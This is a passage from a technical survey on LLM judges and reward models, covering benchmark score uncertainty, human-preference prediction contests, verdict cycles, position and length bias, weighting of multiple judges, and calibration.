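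These prompted models date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so prompted judges can probably do better now than the table shows. In June 2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which gathers published scores, listed best results of 92.1% on RewardBench 2 and 93.3% on JudgeBench, the latter from a judge called OpenRS. Skywork-Reward-V2 still led the page's lists for RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE Preference. These scores may come from different test set-ups, so small gaps between them mean little.

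### How large a lead has to be

Liu and colleagues report that their best Skywork judge scores 83.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 86.2% for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Those scores are averages that weight the four categories equally. The official score weights every pair equally, and by that measure the Skywork judge leads o3-mini, 81.7% to 80.9%.

The two judges got 286 and 283 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs right. The lead of 0.8 points is well below the standard error of either score, which is 2.1 points. The coding category has only 42 pairs, so one pair changes a judge's score by 2.4 points, and the standard error at 80% accuracy is 6.2 points.

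RewardBench 2 is larger, but its final score gives equal weight to six subsets of very different sizes. If we treat each item as right or wrong, the standard error of the Skywork judge's average is about 1.1 points. More than two thirds of the sampling variance comes from the subsets for precise instructions and ties, which together contain 14% of the prompts. The Skywork judge's two-point lead over LMUnit is therefore weak evidence that it would also lead on a new set of prompts.

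### Why rank is not evidence for a loss function

Even a clear lead doesn't show which part of a judge produced it. Malik and colleagues trained 120 judges with the Bradley-Terry loss, varying the starting model, the data and the training settings. The table shows the best average score on RewardBench 2 for each combination. The Tulu data are 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data are that company's older collection of 80,000 pairs.

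| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

Scores range from 63.5% to 73.3% among models of nearly the same size trained with the same loss. This spread is several times the gap between Bradley-Terry judges and direct classifiers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*'s experiment on human labels. Liu and colleagues' judges also differed when trained on the same 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, and a Qwen of the same size scored 82.6%.

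The top entries on a leaderboard may also include few independent results. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 judges on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Among the judges they compared that were built from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, no version with a modified loss beat the original Skywork judge on average, though the LDL-Reward version trailed it by only 0.2 points. This comparison is closer to a fair test of the loss, but it covers only one family of models.

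A high benchmark rank doesn't guarantee a useful judge. When Malik and colleagues had 113 judges pick the best of 16 responses, the quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the judges' RewardBench 2 scores. In reinforcement learning, however, chatbots trained with judges scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% were about equally good, provided the judge and the chatbot came from the same line of models. Some top-scoring judges from a different line barely improved the chatbot.

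### Two contests on human votes

Users of Chatbot Arena write their own prompts and don't have to vote. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the data therefore reflect who uses the site and who votes. Chiang and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* that the crowd's votes agree well with those of experts.

LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site, held a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle with $100,000 in prizes. Entrants trained models on over 55,000 conversations with votes and predicted the votes for 25,000 hidden ones. For each pair of responses, they gave probabilities that A won, B won, or the two tied. Their score was the average cross-entropy, also called log loss.

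Giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third gives a loss of $\log 3 = 1.10$. According to CLIST, a site that tracks contest results, 79th place scored 0.99 and 1,231st place scored 1.09. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the actual vote, not much better than 33%. But the contest was hard even in principle. If every pair split 55% for one answer, 20% for the other and 25% for a tie, a judge that predicted these shares exactly would still score 1.00.

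The winning team used distillation, in which a small model is trained to reproduce a larger one's predictions. According to Golubev's *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*, the team trained large models of about 70 billion parameters on five splits of the data. It then trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the predictions from each split and averaged the resulting weights. The final model is a direct classifier because it takes the question and both answers as one text and outputs three probabilities.

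Li's team came fourth out of 1,849, according to its write-up, *LMSYS*. The team fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on about 88,000 votes, used that model to label 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and then trained a new model on the votes and the labeled pairs together. At test time, the team ran each pair in both orders and averaged the predictions. It also overrode the model in special cases, such as setting the probability of a tie to 88% when the two answers were identical.

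That last rule points to an advantage of direct classifiers in this contest. The standard Bradley-Terry extensions for ties give the same tie probability to every pair with equal scores, whether the two answers are identical or very different but equally good. A direct classifier can detect that the answers are identical. This doesn't show that direct classifiers are better at predicting which answer wins, and a Bradley-Terry judge distilled from the same large models might have come close.

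The follow-up contest left out ties and scored entries by accuracy. WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, and LMSYS ran it from November 2024 to February 2025. It used multilingual votes and had a $50,000 prize fund. *Kaggle_WSDMCup_Multilingual_Chatbot_Arena* (ohmatheus, 2024) describes one entry, a direct classifier that combined the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with simple text features such as counts of digits and punctuation. It reached 68.8% accuracy after one pass through the data and ranked in the top 100. In mid-January, about three weeks before the deadline, the leader had 70.9%.

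### The ceiling set by disagreement

An accuracy of 71% may be close to the best possible. If a share $\omega$ of people prefer A, a perfect judge matches a random person's vote with probability $\max(\omega, 1-\omega)$. Two random people agree with each other with probability $\omega^2+(1-\omega)^2$. Writing $d = |2\omega-1|$ for the size of the majority's lead, these become

$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1+d}{2}, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1+d^2}{2}.$$

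Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, so the best accuracy is at least as high as the agreement between people. If two people agree on an average share $q$ of all pairs, the ceiling lies in the range

$$q \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2q-1}}{2}.$$

With $q = 0.66$, the ceiling ranges from 66%, if people are unanimous on about a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, to 78%, if every pair splits 78 to 22. To determine the ceiling, a developer therefore needs to know both how often people agree and how disagreement varies between pairs. Measuring that variation takes several votes on each pair.

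A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with one another, because it can learn the majority's taste while each person has their own. On *AlpacaEval*, a chatbot evaluation, GPT-4 agrees with human labels 69.2% of the time and humans 65.7%, according to the *AlpacaEval* table reproduced in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025).

One of the Skywork results looks surprisingly high given the ceiling. On PPE Preference, which also uses Chatbot Arena votes, the earlier judges in Liu and colleagues' main comparison scored between 59% and 68%, in line with the contests. The 40-million-pair judge scored 79.8%, almost nine points above the contest leader. People might disagree less about the PPE pairs than about the contest pairs, or the curated data might really be that much better. The public data from which Skywork built its training set might also have included some of the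 same votes.

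## Consistency and cost when judging many responses

A developer often has to rank dozens of responses to one prompt or pick the best one. A Bradley-Terry judge scores each response once, and its scores always form a single ranking. A judge that reads responses in pairs needs many more calls, and its verdicts may contradict one another.

### The cost of comparing every pair

To rank 100 responses, a Bradley-Terry judge computes 100 scores. A pairwise judge that compares every pair makes $100\times 99/2 = 4{,}950$ comparisons, or 9,900 if it judges each pair in both orders. Each comparison includes two responses instead of one, so with both orders the pairwise judge processes between 99 and 198 times as much text, depending on how long the prompt is relative to the responses.

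The extra computation comes from processing responses together, not from allowing more kinds of preference. The General Preference Model can represent cyclic preferences, but it processes each response only once and computes all 4,950 pairwise predictions for 100 responses from the stored vectors.

A developer can also compare only a sample of pairs and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts, as chatbot leaderboards do. Comparing each of 100 responses with 10 others chosen at random takes only 500 comparisons, but the scores are less precise than if every pair were compared. A verdict on an evenly matched pair adds 0.25 to the Fisher information about a response's score. If the other responses' scores were known, the standard error would be about $1/\sqrt{10\times 0.25} = 0.63$ with 10 comparisons per response and 0.20 with all 99. Sampling can therefore separate good responses from bad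 ones, but it may not rank the best few correctly.

Choosing opponents one at a time requires fewer comparisons. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a tournament in which each new chatbot plays about $\log_2 s$ matches against the $s$ chatbots already ranked. Ranking 100 chatbots this way takes 567 matches. Finding only the best of 100 responses takes 99 comparisons if the developer keeps a current winner and compares each new response with it. However, this method relies on transitivity. If the top three responses form a cycle, the winner depends on the order in which the developer compares them.

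A strong language model can also rank a whole list in one call. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o rank the six answers to each MT-Bench question directly. Its rankings matched about 86% of unanimous human preferences, roughly the same as when it compared the answers in pairs. Comparing six answers in pairs, in both orders, takes 30 calls. But ranking the list directly showed more position bias than the other listwise methods they tried.

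### How often verdicts form a cycle

Researchers have mostly measured consistency in language models that were prompted to judge but not trained on preference pairs. The usual measure is the share of triples of responses whose three verdicts form a cycle. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cyclic.

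On long answers to questions, Jahan and colleagues found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports intransitive preferences in 7.6% of samples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 10.8% with the 8-billion-parameter version.

Cycles tend to cluster on particular inputs. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. Depending on the judge, 33% to 50% of the articles had at least one cycle. These percentages make the judges look less consistent than they were, because an article counts even if only one of its 56 triples is cyclic. For one judge's worst article, though, 30.4% of the triples were cyclic, more than coin flips would produce on average. Removing the cycles barely improved the overall rankings, but the cycles did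 help identify articles on which the judge was unreliable.

In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected both verdicts and probabilities from eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, and six replies to each of 60 dialogues. If a judge's probabilities were consistent with a single set of scores, a Bradley-Terry model would rank the responses the same way whether it used the probabilities or only the winners, but the two rankings often differed. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judging coherence, the correlation with human rankings was 0.448 using probabilities and 0.514 using only winners.

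They also report an average cycle rate of 0.44 for judgments of how engaging the dialogue replies were. Among six replies, at most 8 of the 20 triples (40%) can be cyclic, so cycles alone can't explain this figure. Their formula counts loops in both directions, so a judge that always picked the reply shown first would add two loops for every triple. The 0.44 therefore probably includes order effects.

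### Weighting judges by consistency

Developers often combine several judges, and a simple average gives an erratic judge as much influence as a consistent one. Qian and colleagues' BT-sigma model learns how much to trust each judge, without human labels. It gives every response a score $r$ and every judge $k$ a number $d_k$ (the "sigma" in the name), and predicts that judge's probability as

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{d_k}\right).$$

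If A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, a judge with $d_k = 0.5$ should give A a probability of 0.83, while one with $d_k = 4$ should give 0.55. Training fits the scores and the $d_k$ values together. A judge whose probabilities conflict with the shared ranking gets a large $d_k$, so its errors affect the scores less, in proportion to $1/d_k$.

The table shows the average rank correlation with human judgments:

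| Method | Summaries | Dialogue replies | Search passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, eight judges | 0.452 | 0.546 | 0.436 |
| Bradley-Terry, equal weights | 0.494 | 0.585 | 0.453 |
| BT-sigma | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| Best single judge (Gemma 2, 9B), Bradley-Terry | 0.504 | 0.594 | 0.453 |

BT-sigma beats plain averaging by 0.03 to 0.05, but on summaries and dialogue, a Bradley-Terry model with equal weights already achieves most of that gain. The weights themselves add only 0.01 to 0.02. Qian and colleagues credit the rest to the Bradley-Terry model's single ranking, but a more likely cause is that they averaged the two orders before fitting the Bradley-Terry models, while their formula for plain averaging has no such step. The single ranking can't be the reason because they compared every pair equally often, and in that case a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average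 win rate.

The weighted jury is also hardly better than its best member. On dialogue replies, Gemma reached 0.637 when Qian and colleagues used only the winners it picked, well above the jury. A jury is still useful if a developer has no labels and can't tell which judge is best. The search passages are weaker evidence than the other two datasets, because Qian and colleagues kept only the 7 of 21 queries on which the judges weren't close to random.

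The learned reliability $1/d_k$ tracks a judge's consistency more closely than its accuracy. Across the eight judges, its correlation with freedom from cycles was at least 0.90 on both summaries and dialogue, but its correlation with agreement with people was only about 0.7. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges consistently favour long responses, the combined ranking may favour them too.

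Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, weight judges in the same way. With 45 chatbots and up to 18 judges, the weighted model needed fewer comparisons to come close to the ranking from the full data. On Chatbot Arena, weighting raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996.

They also report narrower confidence intervals, but this claim is less convincing. On Chatbot Arena, the average width fell from 0.278 to 0.264, but the distance between the best and worst chatbots' scores fell from 1.93 to 1.31, so the intervals got wider relative to that distance.

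### Correcting for the order of responses

Order effects can be larger than the differences an evaluation is meant to find. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that an evaluation that doesn't balance the order of responses has a bias 1.23 times the size of the median effect. Running both orders cancels the preference for one position, but accuracy depends on how a developer combines the results. When Wang, Zhang and Choi let the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write a rationale and choose A, B or a tie, combining its final verdicts from the two orders gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%.

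Averaging a judge's probabilities over both response orders can also make the judge look much less sensitive to quality than it is, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR*. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, and A is truly 0.8 better than B on the log-odds scale. The judge picks A with probability 0.95 when A comes first and 0.20 when it comes second. The average is 0.58, which still favours A but corresponds to a gap of only 0.30.

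For close pairs, the apparent sensitivity is multiplied by about $1-D^2$, where $D$ is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equal responses minus the probability that it picks the second. In the example, $D = 0.9-0.1 = 0.8$, so the factor is 0.36. A model that weights judges by sensitivity would therefore give this judge too little weight.

OSCAR models the position effect instead of averaging it away. It predicts that judge $k$ picks the response shown first with probability

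$$\sigma\bigl(\gamma_k(r_{\text{first}}-r_{\text{second}})+\beta_k+\text{length and family terms}\bigr),$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the judge's sensitivity and $\beta_k$ its preference for the first position. The family term covers favouritism towards models from the judge's own family.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 65,208 verdicts from four datasets. Adding the position term cut the loss on held-out verdicts by 14% to 23%. Much of this gain comes from predicting the judges' own position bias, which matters little to someone who wants to know what people prefer. When the resulting scores were used to predict 1,689 human votes on MT-Bench, the loss fell by only about 1.5%, from 0.569 to 0.560. The correction did put GPT-4 ahead of Claude v1, matching the human ranking of the six chatbots.

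Xu and colleagues had described the comparisons of one judge, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, as close to random. Liu and colleagues found that it was biased rather than noisy, since it chose the first response in more than 99% of swapped comparisons. Its estimated sensitivity was zero even after the correction, so it was useless as a judge. Averaging the results from both response orders is adequate for many judges. On the dataset with 18 judges, this retained a median of 93% of the corrected sensitivity among the 15 that Liu and colleagues could compare, though only 54% for Llama 4 Scout.

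### When bias looks like quality

A developer can separate the effect of position from that of quality by swapping two responses, which changes neither response. Length is harder to separate from quality. Four language models judged pairs of summaries in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), and the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs. The judges might have been biased towards length, or the longer summaries might have been better.

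Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't settle this. Let $\theta$ be a response's quality, let $x$ be 1 if the response is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and let $c$ be the judge's bias towards elaboration. Leaving position aside, the log-odds that A wins are

$$\theta_A-\theta_B+c\,(x_A-x_B).$$

Adding 0.5 to the quality of every elaborate response and subtracting 0.5 from $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged. An elaborate response with quality 1 and a bonus of 0.5 wins just as often as one with quality 1.5 and no bonus, so we can't distinguish the two cases, however many comparisons we collect.

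A correction for length therefore depends on an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. If the assumption is false, the correction removes real differences in quality from the scores. Xu and colleagues tested how well judges found the five best answers out of 30. With a simulated judge that had no bias, the ordinary model found 86% of the best answers and the corrected model found 79%.

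In the test with real judges, the answers were written so that elaboration was unrelated to quality, which made the correction's assumption true. For five of the 15 judges, the share of the best answers they found rose 20 to 32 percentage points with the correction, including from 50% to 82% for Llama 3.1. Most of the stronger judges already found all the best answers, so the correction changed nothing for them. On real summaries, where human raters also tended to prefer longer ones, the correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

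Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to get the missing information. A developer can write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and have the judge compare them. The two versions are equal in quality, so the verdict measures the bias directly. Alternatively, the developer can collect some trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. In their experiments, no harmful correction passed this test with 10 or more labels, but only 59% of the useful ones passed even with 40.

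The same proof doesn't quite apply to OSCAR's length term, because OSCAR scores whole chatbots, and each chatbot writes answers of many lengths. But OSCAR treats a chatbot's quality as the same across all its answers, so if a chatbot's longer answers are also its better ones, OSCAR may still count some quality as length bias.

### Scoring separately or comparing side by side

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, argue that comparing two responses side by side makes superficial differences, such as a confident tone, more influential. They tested this on ordinary MT-Bench answers and on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which the worse response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The table gives the accuracy of prompted judges in percent:

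| Judge | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, side by side | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Separate scoring did better on every adversarial test, but its lead shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 with GPT-4o. Side-by-side judging did better on MT-Bench, though Jeong and colleagues' coarse scores probably exaggerate its lead. When Wang, Zhang and Choi averaged over GPT-4o's distribution of possible scores and tested only pairs on which people agreed, separate scoring was about 3 points behind instead of 17.

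Jeong and colleagues checked 100 wrong verdicts from side-by-side judges and found that 64 came with an explanation that correctly described what was wrong with the worse response. They therefore had judges evaluate each response separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 78.1% but lowered it on MT-Bench from 67.2% to 64.1%. A developer can reuse the separate evaluations, so 100 responses require only 100 evaluations, plus a final verdict for each pair.

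Tripathi and colleagues found a similar weakness. They took responses that a judge had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing the content. Side-by-side verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases and separate scores in 9%. A low flip rate isn't necessarily good, since a judge that gives every response the same score has a flip rate of zero. But they also measured accuracy, using formatting instructions that a program could check. Making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of side-by-side judging, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before.

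Later tests are more favourable to comparison. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when a response uses information about the user appropriately. Side-by-side judging was 89.0% accurate. Separate scoring favoured the right response in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and favoured the wrong one in only about 1%. Counting each tie as half right would raise the accuracy of separate scoring to 81%. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) also found an advantage for comparison, but it disappeared after the scores were recalibrated.

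*Ask Which, Not How Good* found that side-by-side verdicts also distinguish chatbots more reliably than separate rubric scores, no matter how many test items a developer adds. But reliability only means that a repeated evaluation would give similar results, so a reliable judge can still be biased, for example by always rewarding a confident tone.

Separate scoring therefore does worse mainly because it produces ties. This matters less for a trained Bradley-Terry judge, whose scores are continuous and rarely tie. Scoring responses separately also doesn't guarantee that style won't sway the judge, as the earlier RM-Bench results show.

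### Cycles and ties that may be real

A judge that compares two responses side by side can prefer one even when they are equally good. Tripathi and colleagues tested judges on pairs designed to be equal in quality. When scoring the responses separately, the judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When comparing them side by side, the same judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that forced choices often changed when the comparison was repeated, even when a judge's separate scores barely differed.

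A judge can also give two responses identical scores but prefer one when comparing them directly. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one speech judge gave louder recordings the same scores as the originals when it rated them separately, but preferred the louder version 59% of the time when it compared the two.

*TrustJudge* (2025) counts verdicts as inconsistent if A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. That is too strict if judges can't perceive small differences. For example, if A, B and C have scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and a judge notices only differences of at least 1, those scores explain both ties and A's win over C.

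Some cycles may also be legitimate. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) links cycles to queries for which documents can be relevant in several valid ways. The title of *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) states a similar finding. A Bradley-Terry judge would produce a ranking without cycles even in these cases, so its consistency is not evidence that a single ranking exists.

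### Calibration

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared judges' predicted preferences with the average human vote on MT-Bench, using the squared error. These are their results without rationales:

| Judge | Method | Accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Separate scores | 81.5% | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Side by side | 76.5% | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | Separate scores | 83.2% | 0.097 |
| GPT-4o | Six answers in one list | 85.9% | 0.133 |

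Squared error depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so Llama's side-by-side judgments might do worse only because they are less accurate. This can't explain GPT-4o's results, where listing was more accurate than separate scoring but had a larger squared error. The probabilities from listing were probably too extreme. Rationales can also make probabilities too extreme, because they narrow the judge's distribution over verdicts.

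Good calibration on pairs doesn't make a score comparable across prompts. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' scores for individual responses shifted considerably with the language of the text, while their accuracy at ordering two responses stayed fairly stable. A fixed cut-off would therefore be stricter for some languages than for others.

None of these experiments compares the calibration of a Bradley-Terry judge and a direct classifier trained on the same preference pairs. They also don't show how often a trained direct classifier produces cycles, or how often people would produce them on the same responses. Without the rate for people, we can't tell how much of a judge's 5% or 15% cycle rate is error and how much correctly predicts people's preferences.
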